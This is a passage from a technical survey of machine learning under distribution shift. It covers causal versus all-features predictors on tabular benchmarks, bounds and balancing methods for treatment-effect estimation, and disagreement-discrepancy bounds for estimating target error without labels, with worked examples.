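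The earlier example with a risk factor X₁ and a test result X₂ shows how this can work. Suppose the test is wrong 10% of the time at one training hospital and 20% at another. A positive result means a 90% chance of disease at the first and an 80% chance at the second, so no single probability is right for both. The risk factor implies a 75% chance at each hospital, so a classifier based on X₁ alone meets the condition. If the test were wrong 10% of the time at both hospitals, X₂ would also meet the condition, so the condition would not lead IRM to discard X₂.

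The condition is hard to impose exactly on a neural network, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty depends on how fast the loss in each environment would change if the network's output were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. This rate is zero when the output is already optimally scaled for that environment. The penalty is the sum of the squared rates, multiplied by a strength λ. A small λ leaves ordinary training almost unchanged, and a very large λ can reduce accuracy. Nastl and Hardt tried values of λ between 0.1 and 100,000.

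They tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training groups. None of the methods outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. Their performance usually fell between that of models trained on the two causal feature lists, and in three tasks IRM was indistinguishable from one or both of those models. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the methods learned something close to a causal selection of features or simply had low predictive power.

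*Causal discovery* algorithms, which infer parts of the graph from data, were even less helpful. Invariant causal prediction looks for sets of features whose relation with the label passes a test of invariance across the training groups. It returned causes of the label in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which uses tests of conditional independence, returned some in four of 14 tasks, and a version that allows for hidden variables in one of 14.

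Several of the causes the algorithms selected were implausible. The PC algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, and high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes. In a preliminary run on 1,000 records, another algorithm listed being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. Models using the features that PC and the other two algorithms selected never did better than models using the arguably causal features.

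Having few training groups may be part of the problem. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a test, run after training, that scores how causal each feature is. In its simulations, every feature scored exactly zero when there were two environments, however large the shift between them. With three or more environments and sufficiently large shifts, the score could separate causal from non-causal features perfectly. But it failed when one of three environments was unshifted and the other two had equal and opposite shifts. The AUC was then 0.58 for moderate shifts and 0.32 for large ones, which is worse than guessing.

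### Why more features might transfer better

Nastl and Hardt think ordinary tabular data are unlikely to meet the assumptions of the theorems about causal predictors, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves. They add that social scientists have little reason to expect causal relations to be universal. Smaller classes, for instance, may have improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They leave it to supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks on which these methods succeed.

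#### Hidden confounders and stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues suggest a more specific reason, which is that the distribution of a hidden confounder U changes between environments. Suppose the label's distribution given both the features and U is the same everywhere. In environment e, the relation between the observed features and the label is then

P_e(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) · P_e(u | x)

The first factor never changes, but the second does whenever U has a different distribution among people with the same features. P(y | x) can therefore change even if x contains every observed cause. Adding a feature w can help if it carries information about U. If w revealed U completely, P(y | x, w) would be the same in every environment, whether or not w was a cause of the label.

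The linear example with a hidden confounder from the previous section gives an idea of the size of this effect. In that example, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where A, H and both noise terms have a variance of 1 in the training data. With A fixed at 0 and H shifted by 2 in the target, the squared error was 21 for the causal coefficient and 10.3 for least squares. Suppose we add a feature W = H + noise, with a noise variance of 0.25. Least squares on the training data then predicts about 1.18X + 1.45W, and its squared error in the same target is about 2.2. W neither causes Y nor results from it, so a causal model would not include it.

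Some of the useful non-causal features in the 16 tasks could play this role. Nastl and Hardt removed such features one at a time, and target accuracy fell significantly when they removed a person's relationship to the head of the household (food stamps and income), the state and year (public health coverage), or the hospital (sepsis). They suggest that these features carry information about a household's circumstances, economic conditions, or the kinds of patients a hospital treats. We cannot tell from this experiment whether a feature is useful because it stands in for a shifting confounder or because it is a stable correlate of the label.

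Reddy and colleagues also extended their simulation of a pooled trend with the wrong sign. IRM, V-REx and Group DRO learned the wrong trend too. Adding summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, to the regression's inputs recovered the right direction but left much of the error. A user can calculate these statistics for a new environment without labels. Adding a feature informative about the confounder worked better, and adding the confounder itself worked best. In a second simulation, the error fell as they added more features that the confounder influenced.

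Their more general argument concerns *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They split the information that predictions carry about the label into three parts:

- the information that the features carry about the label within each environment;
- minus the portion of the features' information that the predictor fails to use;
- plus a correction for differences between environments.

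They argue that the correction is zero if a hidden confounder affects both features and label, and if the features are either all causes or all effects of the label. They therefore conclude that a learner should focus on relations specific to each environment instead of looking for invariant ones.

The correction is not zero in general. Suppose two states each contain half the households, the confounder is always 0 in one state and always 1 in the other, and a feature matches the confounder in 90% of households. Let the label be 1 with probability 90% if the feature and confounder are both 1, 10% if both are 0, and 50% if they differ. The feature carries about 0.42 bits of information about the label in the pooled data, but only 0.06 within each state. The proof relies on conditioning on a common effect to strengthen the association between its causes. Such conditioning can create an association,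 but it can also weaken an existing one. The narrower claim that stand-ins for a confounder can help does not depend on this step.

#### The evidence for confounding

Reddy and colleagues used mutual information with the environment to estimate how much P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) differ between environments in the eight real datasets. All four estimates were above zero on every dataset, which the researchers take as a sign of hidden confounding.

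For P(Y | X), they report values of about 2 on seven of the eight datasets. These values are impossible, because a yes-or-no label cannot share more than 1 bit of information with anything. The four quantities must also satisfy

I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

where E is the environment and each side is the information that the features and label together carry about it. Solving for I(Y; E | X) from the other three estimates gives values between about 0.02 for unemployment and 0.42 for public health coverage. The direction of the finding may therefore be right, but the change in P(Y | X) is much smaller than reported, and on some datasets it is close to zero.

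A change in P(Y | X) would not prove that a confounder exists. Different eligibility rules for food stamps would also change P(Y | X), and adding features of the household might not remove that change. Reddy and colleagues got their list of possible confounders by asking the language model GPT-4o, so the list provides hypotheses to investigate rather than evidence.

They also found that the first part of their decomposition minus the second was larger for more accurate methods. If the correction is zero, this difference equals the information the predictions carry about the label. More accurate predictions usually carry more information, so this correlation would be likely with or without hidden confounding.

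#### A simpler explanation

Nastl and Hardt mention that all groups may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, a possibility that requires no hidden variable. In that case, the most accurate predictor for one group is also the most accurate for every other, so they suggest approximating the best predictor on all available features as closely as possible.

This holds in general only if the weights that turn one group into another depend on the features alone. Multiplying the frequency of each x by a positive weight w(x) leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, so the more likely label at each x stays the same. Under this kind of shift, called covariate shift with overlap, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable error in the source or the target.

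If the weights also depend on the label, the best prediction can change. In the earlier label shift example, the chance of disease after a positive test fell from 90% to 50% when the share of sick people fell from half to one in ten. If fewer than one in ten people are sick, the best prediction after a positive test becomes "healthy".

The two explanations can both be right, because the best prediction depends only on which label is more likely. If a shift in a confounder lowers the probability of a label from 80% to 65%, P(Y | X) changes but the best prediction stays the same. A model's predicted probabilities would become less accurate, but its classification accuracy would not fall relative to that of the best possible classifier.

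Labels from the target can help separate the explanations. If the features alone account for the differences between groups, a good model fitted to the source should do about as well in the target as one fitted to plenty of target data. If the model fitted to the target does much better, as in the kidney transplant study, the relation between features and labels may have changed, or the source may have had too few people like those in the target.

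### Reported gains from causal structure

Several studies report that causal information makes models more robust. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies automated feature engineering, which builds new features by combining and transforming existing ones. The method first estimates a causal graph and sorts features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how. They get a larger reward for improving accuracy when the new features rely on causes, with weights of 1.0 for direct causes, 0.6 for indirect causes and 0.2 for other features.

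The method was tested on Folktables, a set of prediction tasks based on US census surveys. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are actually positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. Each cell gives the source score, then the target score.

| Shift | Original features | Engineered without causal guidance | Engineered with causal guidance |
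|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.37 | 0.79 / 0.72 |

These are large improvements on the target, and in the first two rows performance on the source is almost unchanged. But the causal graph only influences the search, and the final model can use any feature. It is therefore an all-features model in the sense used here, and the result does not conflict with Nastl and Hardt's. The Folktables comparison did not include a version restricted to causes.

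It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the graph. The method without causal guidance was a separate system that also differed in other ways. Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the graph with correlation-based groups in their own system, which lowered performance by 8% on one dataset and 3% on another, but those tests involved no shift. They used boosted trees with default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs, so tuning might have raised the scores for the original features.

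Two further tests show how the advantage depends on the assumptions. On a simulated version of an industrial dataset with a known graph, the causally guided method was 4.3% better than the alternative after the researchers hid one true parent of the label, but only 1.2% better after they hid three. When they changed the label mechanism, the advantage persisted for small and moderate changes and disappeared for the largest. This fits the theory, because a learned causal relation is of little use once it has changed.

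#### Critical care

In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict six outcomes within the next 24 hours, including kidney injury, sepsis and death. They used data on about 187,000 patients from two American databases. They trained the network on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on those aged 76 or over. Separately, they trained it on admissions before 2014 and tested it on later ones.

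When Cheng and colleagues restricted their network to the variables it had identified as causes, on average about half of the 39 available, it matched or beat IRM, V-REx, Group DRO and dropout in most comparisons, although those methods used all the variables. The network did better still when it also used all the variables. Comparing two versions of one network is closer to a test of causal selection than comparing different methods, and the result agrees with Nastl and Hardt's.

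The selected variables may not be causes in the sense of the theorem either. The method counts a variable as a cause if changing it changes the network's prediction, and a penalty keeps the number of such variables small. It also assumes that an outcome never influences the measurements. Its "causes" of kidney injury therefore include creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail and which doctors use to diagnose the injury. The restricted version shows that a model can transfer well with fewer variables, but the reason could be sparsity instead of causality.

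#### Images and changed treatments

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) applies causal ideas to a network's internal features. Its method creates versions of an input that differ only in ways that should not affect the label. It then finds the direction in which the network's representation varies most across these versions and removes that direction before making a prediction. The method improved performance on five real datasets, but someone must know which alterations leave the causes unchanged. This is easier to judge for the background of a photograph than for a person's marital status.

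For image classification, Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, object that a feature can be invariant across environments without being useful for prediction. They score each feature by whether it is necessary and sufficient for the prediction, and report consistent improvements on benchmarks with several environments. Nastl and Hardt also point to promising results for causal methods on wildlife photographs and on separating urban from non-urban images. Their findings come from tabular data and may not extend to images, where a background can match the label almost perfectly in the source and then change completely in the target.

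They also concede two medical cases in which causal reasoning may help. In the first, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was low enough for them to be treated at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others in the hospital data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these data would rate them as low-risk, although at home they would not get the treatment that kept them alive. Keeping only causal features would not fix this, since asthma does influence survival, so the user has to recognise that sending these patients home would change their treatment.

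In the second case, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance fell sharply when the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, because the new system recorded measurements differently. But models remained surprisingly accurate when experts first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. Nastl and Hardt say this result supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. The result may equally show that a feature should mean the same thing before and after a change of software.

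### Causes inside a language model

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses "causal" in a different sense. Its features are variables inside a language model, and a feature is causal if changing it changes the model's answer in the expected way. The task is to predict whether that answer is correct. Researchers can change these variables directly, so they can establish by experiment which features are causal, which Nastl and Hardt could not do with survey data.

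In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers use prompts that the model answers correctly to locate the part of its internal state that records how the price compares with a limit. For a new prompt, they copy this part into other prompts and check whether the answers change as they should. If the answers do, the researchers predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

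On familiar prompts, the causal method predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.91, while a classifier trained on the model's state at the last word of the prompt reached 0.96. When the researchers changed the currency format, the AUC fell to 0.86 for the causal method and 0.63 for the classifier. Across the five tasks, the causal method had the best results on eight of the ten kinds of shift.

This is good evidence that the variables a system uses can predict its behaviour better than variables that only correlate with success. But Huang and colleagues were predicting the behaviour of a fixed model whose workings they could manipulate. A hospital or welfare office has to predict real-world outcomes whose causes are uncertain and partly unmeasured, and the process that produces the label may change.

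## Bounding error in treatment-effect models

The causal models discussed so far predict an outcome from its causes. A *treatment-effect model* estimates how much a treatment would change the outcome for a person with given features. The decision about pneumonia patients with asthma required such a model because it depended on what would happen to them without intensive care.

Each person has two *potential outcomes*, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it, but the data contain only one of them. Let m₁(x) and m₀(x) be the averages of Y₁ and Y₀ among people with features x. The effect of the treatment for these people is τ(x) = m₁(x) − m₀(x). A simple way to estimate τ(x) is to fit one model, f₁, to treated people and another, f₀, to untreated people, then subtract f₀(x) from f₁(x).

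This requires f₁ to predict outcomes for untreated people too, who may differ a lot from the treated people it learned from. For f₁, the treated group is the source and the untreated group is the target, and for f₀ the roles are reversed. Neither model has target labels, because nobody can observe the outcome a person would have had in the other group.

### The bound and its terms

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, bound the average squared error of the estimated effect over the whole population:

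effect error ≤ 2( ε₁ + ε₀ + B·IPM − 2σ² )

- ε₁ is the expected squared error of f₁ on treated people, and ε₀ that of f₀ on untreated people. Both concern observed outcomes.
- IPM stands for *integral probability metric*, a distance between the two groups. It is the largest difference between their averages of any function in a chosen family G. Two examples are the Wasserstein distance and the kernel mean distance. Shalit and colleagues apply it to a representation Φ(x), the features that a network computes from x.
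- B is a constant large enough that each model's expected loss, as a function of the representation, belongs to G after division by B.
- σ² is the smaller of the noise variances of Y₁ and Y₀. Noise adds to the error in predicting outcomes but not to the error in the average effect, so the bound subtracts it.

The proof starts from the error in the effect, which is the error of f₁ minus the error of f₀. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the squared error in the effect is at most twice the sum of the two models' squared errors over everyone, after subtracting noise. By the definitions of B and the IPM, the squared error of f₁ on untreated people is at most ε₁ + B·IPM. Its squared error over everyone is therefore at most ε₁ + (1 − u)·B·IPM, where u is the share of people who receive the treatment. Likewise, the squared error of f₀ over everyone is at most ε₀ + u·B·IPM. Substituting these two results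 into the limit on the effect error gives the bound. In a randomised trial the groups have the same distribution, so the IPM is zero.

The bound has no λ because G contains the models' losses against the true outcomes, whereas the discrepancy compares models only with each other. But B then depends on the true outcome distributions, which are unknown. For the Wasserstein distance, B grows with how quickly those distributions change with the features. Shalit and colleagues say that B cannot be computed for most distances, and they treat it as part of a setting that the user tunes. In practice, the bound therefore provides a training objective but not a numerical limit on the error. *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (2025) extends the argument to several treatments by comparing every pair of groups, under the same condition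 on the loss.

### The assumptions that replace a small λ

Besides the condition on B, Shalit and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- *No hidden confounder*: among people with the same features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes.
- *Overlap*: people with any given features have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.
- *Invertible representation*: the original features can be reconstructed exactly from Φ(x).

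*Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first assumption is covariate shift in another form. It lets treated people with features x stand in for untreated people with the same features, and it cannot be tested with observational data. The paper also points out that the inequality can hold without overlap, but it then relies on the condition on B wherever only one group has data.

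A small example shows what a hidden confounder does. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and a drug adds 2 points to every patient's recovery score:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the drug | 6 | 12 |
| Score without the drug | 4 | 10 |

Doctors give the drug to 95% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones. The data record only age, which is unrelated to severity, treatment and recovery. The best prediction is then 6.3 for treated patients and 9.7 for untreated ones. The estimated effect is −3.4, which makes the drug look harmful even though it helps.

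The user can't compute anything that would reveal the problem. The squared error on observed outcomes is 1.71 in each group. Half the patients of every age take the drug, so overlap seems to hold, and the distance between the groups is zero. Even without subtracting any noise, the apparent bound is 2 × (1.71 + 1.71) = 6.84, but the squared error of the effect is 5.4² = 29.16.

The theorem's inequality is still correct, but its ε₁ is the error that f₁ would have if doctors treated patients regardless of severity. That error is 16.29, and so is the corresponding error of f₀. With a noise variance of 9, the bound becomes 2 × (16.29 + 16.29 − 18) = 29.16, which equals the true error, but calculating it requires knowing the missing outcomes.

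### What balancing gained in the original experiments

Based on the bound, Shalit and colleagues propose counterfactual regression, which trains a network to predict observed outcomes while making the two groups look alike in its representation. A shared set of layers computes the representation, and two separate branches predict the outcome with and without treatment. Each person's record trains only the branch for the treatment that person received. The training objective adds α times the distance between the groups to the prediction error, so a larger α balances the groups more strongly. With α = 0, the method is called TARNet.

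The first test used data on 747 children from a trial of home visits by specialists. An earlier researcher had removed all treated children with nonwhite mothers. The remaining 139 treated children differed systematically from the 608 untreated children. The outcomes were simulated, so the true effects were known. The table gives errors on held-out children, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

| Method | Root mean squared error of individual effects | Error in average effect |
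|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regressions | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| TARNet, no balancing | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Balancing, kernel mean distance | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Balancing, Wasserstein distance | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Balancing with the Wasserstein distance reduced the error in individual effects by a fifth but hardly changed the error in the average effect. Most of the advantage over the older methods came from the network itself.

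The second test, on job training and unemployment, combined a randomised experiment (297 treated and 425 untreated people) with 2,490 untreated people from a survey. True individual effects were unknown, so Shalit and colleagues used *policy risk*, which is 1 minus the average outcome (here, employment) if only the people the model expects to benefit get the training. Policy risk was 0.21 with or without balancing. They suggest that the gain was small because they could evaluate the models only on the randomised part, where the treated and untreated groups were already alike.

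Johansson and colleagues offer another explanation. Some features influence who gets the treatment but not the outcome. They increase the distance between the groups without helping prediction, so a representation can safely leave them out. In the simulations, each feature's coefficient had a 60% chance of being zero, so there were many such features to leave out, whereas experts had picked the job-training features for their relevance. Even in the simulations, too much balancing increased the error, which fell until α was about 1 and rose again once α exceeded 2.

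### When balancing discards a confounder

Recording severity would solve the problem in the drug example, but balancing could bring it back. With severity coded as 0 or 1, a model that uses it can predict every outcome exactly, but the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.9. A representation that drops severity has a distance of zero and a prediction error of 1.71. When α exceeds 1.71/0.9 = 1.9, the representation without severity has a lower training objective than the one with it, and the estimated effect is again −3.4.

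An invertible representation cannot lose a confounder such as severity, but Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) found in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* that most methods don't enforce invertibility. *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (2024) adds that bounds of this family usually assume invertibility, so they have no term for lost confounders. Domain-adversarial training has a similar problem.

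Melnychuk and colleagues compared methods on the home-visit data and on a partly simulated dataset with 785 features, built from images of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of treatment decisions that differed from the best decision. The representations had five numbers for the home-visit data and seven for the digit data.

| Balancing | Home visits | Digit images |
|---|---|---|
| None (TARNet) | 3.2% | 11.2% |
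| Kernel mean distance, α = 0.1 | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| Kernel mean distance, α = 0.5 | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| Wasserstein, α = 1 | 1.9% | 24.6% |
| Wasserstein, α = 2 | 2.0% | 31.7% |

The same kind of balancing that helped on the first dataset more than doubled the errors on the second. A likely reason is that balancing removed information about confounders. It may also have removed information about who benefits most, which would make the estimates less specific to each individual without introducing confounding.

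To remedy this, they estimate a range for the effect instead of a single number. For each person, they compare the odds of treatment given all the features with the odds given only the representation. A large ratio is a sign that the representation has lost information about who gets treated. In the drug example, the odds for severe patients are 19 to 1, but they become 1 to 1 when severity is dropped, so the ratio is 19. The resulting range is about −3.7 to 2, which includes the true effect. It also includes zero, so someone using the method would defer the decision instead of advising against the drug.

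On the digit images, with the Wasserstein distance and α = 1, deferring such cases cut the error rate among the remaining decisions from 24.6% to about 14.1%. With the kernel mean distance and α = 0.5, however, the error rate rose by 19 points. The method also cannot detect an unrecorded confounder, since it relies on the full set of features.

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, compare balancing with two-stage methods, which first estimate the outcomes and the probability of treatment, then fit the effect in a way that is insensitive to small errors in those estimates. They conclude that balancing relies on effects varying little among people for whom overlap is poor, and that it cannot replace the two-stage correction when this assumption is false. They recommend using a learned representation as the input to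 a two-stage method.

### Weighting instead of discarding

Weights can make the groups alike without removing any features. Johansson and colleagues prove that the error of f₁ over everyone is at most

weighted error on treated people + (1 − u)·B·IPM(untreated, weighted treated)

where a treated person with features x counts u + (1 − u)·w(x) times in the first term and w(x) times in the distance. If overlap holds and w(x) is the density ratio between the untreated and treated groups, the distance is zero and the bound is exact, apart from sampling error. The general bound of Ben-David and colleagues lacks this property.

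Reweighting increases the sampling error. In the drug example with severity recorded, 5% of treated patients have mild illness, compared with 95% of untreated ones, so each treated patient with mild illness gets a weight of 19. Among 100 treated patients, the five with mild illness carry 95% of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as precise as an average over five or six patients.

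Johansson and colleagues therefore let the network learn the weights, with a penalty on uneven ones. More even weights leave some distance between the groups but reduce the sampling error. In tests on the home-visit data with a deliberately small network, learned weights made the results less sensitive to setting α too high, because the network could reduce the distance by changing the weights instead of discarding information. The best results combined a considerably larger α with only a small penalty on uneven weights.

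### Choosing between effect estimators

Among several finished estimators, the one with the lowest bound may not give the best effect estimate, even in a randomised trial with no noise. Suppose model A predicts both potential outcomes 3 points too high, while model B predicts one of them 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low. A's errors cancel, so its effect estimate is perfect, but its bound is 2 × (9 + 9) = 36. B has a squared effect error of 4 and a bound of only 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) likewise warns that a model that predicts outcomes more accurately can give worse effect estimates.

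With observational data, the unknown B adds to the difficulty, because it can differ between representations. On the home-visit data, Shalit and colleagues used their training objective to decide when to stop training, but chose α and the network's size with a proxy. The proxy fills in each person's missing outcome with the outcome of the most similar person in the other group. According to *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025), many authors have followed them. *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning* (2025) uses a related bound to decide whose outcomes to collect, not which estimator to trust.

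Recent papers on selection propose other criteria:

- *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* suggests first discarding models that predict outcomes very badly, and then comparing the value of the treatment decisions that the others imply on held-out data.
- *Structure-Adaptive Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Kernel Methods* (2026) splits the data into three parts. The first trains the candidates, the second builds a proxy for the unobserved effect, and the third scores the candidates against that proxy. The method comes with a guarantee on the selected model's squared error.
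- *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) compares estimators by relative error. This makes the task easier because the square of the unknown effect cancels when one subtracts one estimator's squared error from another's.

*Model selection with uncertainty in estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) cautions that which of two models is better can depend on the sample size. A comparison that trains them on half the data may therefore favour the model that would be worse if both were trained on all of it.

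A hidden confounder can mislead these criteria as well as the bound. In the drug example, if the held-out data don't record severity, the estimated average score would be 6.3 if everyone took the drug and 9.7 if nobody did, while the true averages are 9 and 7. Using data from a randomised trial would remove this bias, but if the trial is small, the criteria can still select the wrong model by chance. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) shows that this risk depends partly on the auxiliary outcome models used in the selection score, and uses data from outside the trial to improve them.

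## Choosing a model without target labels

For predictors, as for effect estimators, the model with the lowest upper bound may not be the best. Suppose a theorem limits model A's target error to 20% and model B's to 30%. A's true error could be 18% and B's 6%. Separate bounds on the two errors show which model is better only if one model's upper bound is below the other's lower bound. Otherwise, ranking models by their upper bounds is a heuristic, and the user needs evidence that it usually works.

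Swapping source and target in the proof of Theorem 2 gives a lower bound: a model's target error is at least its source error minus both the discrepancy and λ. This bound is rarely high enough to show that one model is better than another. Suppose A and B have source errors of 5% and 8%, and λ is zero. A's target error is at most 5% plus the discrepancy, and B's is at least 8% minus the discrepancy, so the bounds guarantee that A is better only if the discrepancy is below 1.5 percentage points. Once the discrepancy reaches 8 points, B's lower bound is zero.

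Unlabelled target inputs can limit how far apart two models' target errors can be, without any assumption about labels. If the models give different answers on 3% of target inputs, their target errors differ by at most 3 percentage points, because on every other input both are right or both are wrong. A user who finds a difference this small can choose on other grounds, such as cost.

### The disagreement discrepancy

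Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one trained network h instead of every model in a class. They define

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

which is the rate at which h and h′ disagree in the target minus the rate in the source. If y* is the true labelling function, disagreeing with y* is the same as making an error, so

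ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

This is an identity, so nothing has made it loose, but its last term requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a *critic*, a second model trained to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They assume that

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

In other words, the assumption is that h's shift gap measured against the critic's answers is at least as large as its gap measured against the true labels. This replaces the assumption that λ is small. The argument for it is that the critic is trained specifically to make this network fail, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. As Rosenfeld and Garg point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling terms, so the proof adds little to it. They value the assumption because it is simple enough for a user to judge when it might fail.

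The bound can fail. In the example of the odd and even hundredths, the best critic among the cut-off rules has a disagreement discrepancy of 0.02, which gives a bound of 10%. If the target labels are reversed, the true error is 90%, but the bound is still 10%.

The full theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) )

The hats mark estimates from held-out samples of n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs. The bound has no VC dimension term because the user fixes the critic before measuring its disagreements on fresh inputs, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. With 10,000 source inputs and 99% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.19 for 68 target inputs and 0.03 for 10,000. If the bounds for 200 candidates must all hold at once, the user has to divide δ by 200, which raises the sampling term for 10,000 target inputs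 to 0.05.

#### Training the critic

The critic is a linear function of either the network's internal features or its *logits*, the scores it computes for each class. On source inputs, the critic learns from the ordinary logistic loss, with the predictions of h as labels. On target inputs, the loss is

log₂( 1 + exp( s − s̄ ) )

where s is the critic's score for the class that h predicts, and s̄ is its average score for the other classes. Whenever the critic agrees with h, s is at least as high as s̄ and the loss is at least 1. The loss approaches 0 as s falls below s̄.

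An earlier method instead maximised the cross-entropy loss on target inputs. That loss has no upper limit, so a critic can make it very large by disagreeing very strongly with h on a few inputs while agreeing on the rest. Training with the new loss gave larger discrepancies on average, which makes the bound safer.

#### Results on 11 image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 vision datasets, which included everyday objects, satellite images and the tumour slides. They compared it with four estimators based on *confidence*, the probability that a network assigns to its own answer:

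- *Average confidence* predicts an error of 1 minus the average confidence on target inputs.
- *Difference of confidences* adds the fall in average confidence from source to target to the source error.
- *Average thresholded confidence* finds the threshold below which the share of source inputs equals the source error, then counts the share of target inputs below it.
- *Confidence optimal transport* measures how far the predicted probabilities on target inputs are from the source labels.

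In the table, "mean error" is the average distance between the predicted and true target error.

| Method | Ordinary features: mean error | Coverage | Domain-adversarial features: mean error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.017 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.084 | 0.183 |
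| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 0.256 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 0.989 | 0.094 | 0.750 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 0.756 | 0.064 | 0.417 |

An estimator that was too high as often as too low would have a coverage of about 0.5. The confidence-based estimators had a coverage of only 0.12 to 0.30 on ordinary features, so they usually underestimated the error. They were furthest off where the true error was high.

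A user can make these estimates more cautious by adding a constant learned from other datasets. When Rosenfeld and Garg did this for average thresholded confidence, aiming for 95% coverage, its coverage rose to 0.944 and its mean error rose to 0.150, the same as for the critic on logits. But when it still underestimated the error, it did so by almost 9 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

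The researchers also used target labels to check the assumption directly. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, they confirmed it with near certainty in 26% of cases for logits and 56% for features. In the other cases, they could neither confirm nor refute it. All 11 datasets contain images, so these results may not hold for tabular data such as hospital or census records.

#### Why domain-adversarial features break the bound

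Domain-adversarial training makes source and target features hard to tell apart, which also limits the discrepancy a critic can reach. A critic with a disagreement discrepancy of Δ can serve as a domain classifier that labels an input "target" whenever the critic disagrees with h. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, this classifier's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. If training keeps every such classifier at or below 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10, however many target errors the network makes. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, the features match perfectly and every target prediction is wrong, yet the bound would be zero apart from the sampling term.

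This explains why coverage fell to 0.75 for logits. It also makes the bound risky for model selection, because picking the model with the lowest bound from a mixed pool favours models whose training has made the bound too low.

#### A wrong ranking of causal and all-features models

The bound can also fail on ordinary features. In the earlier example, where X₁ is a parent of the label and X₂ is a child, suppose X₂ differs from the label on 10% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The causal model uses X₁ as its prediction, and the all-features model uses X₂. If critics may use both features, the best critic for each model is the other model, because the two disagree on 30% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs.

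The bound is therefore 35% for the causal model and 20% for the all-features model, but their true errors are 25% and 30%. The all-features bound is invalid because label noise made the disagreement rise by only 10 points when the child's error rate rose by 20. The two models also have equal discrepancies at every higher child error rate, so the all-features model always gets the lower bound. Restricting the causal model's critic to X₁ lowers the causal bound to 25%, the model's true error, but the bounds still rank the two models incorrectly.

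*ODD* addresses a different weakness, which arises where source and target inputs overlap. There, training pushes the critic to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on similar target inputs, which makes training unstable and the critic too pessimistic. *ODD* multiplies each target input's loss by a domain classifier's probability that the input came from the target, so target inputs that resemble source inputs get little weight. This gave tighter bounds on several real datasets, and coverage remained reliable.

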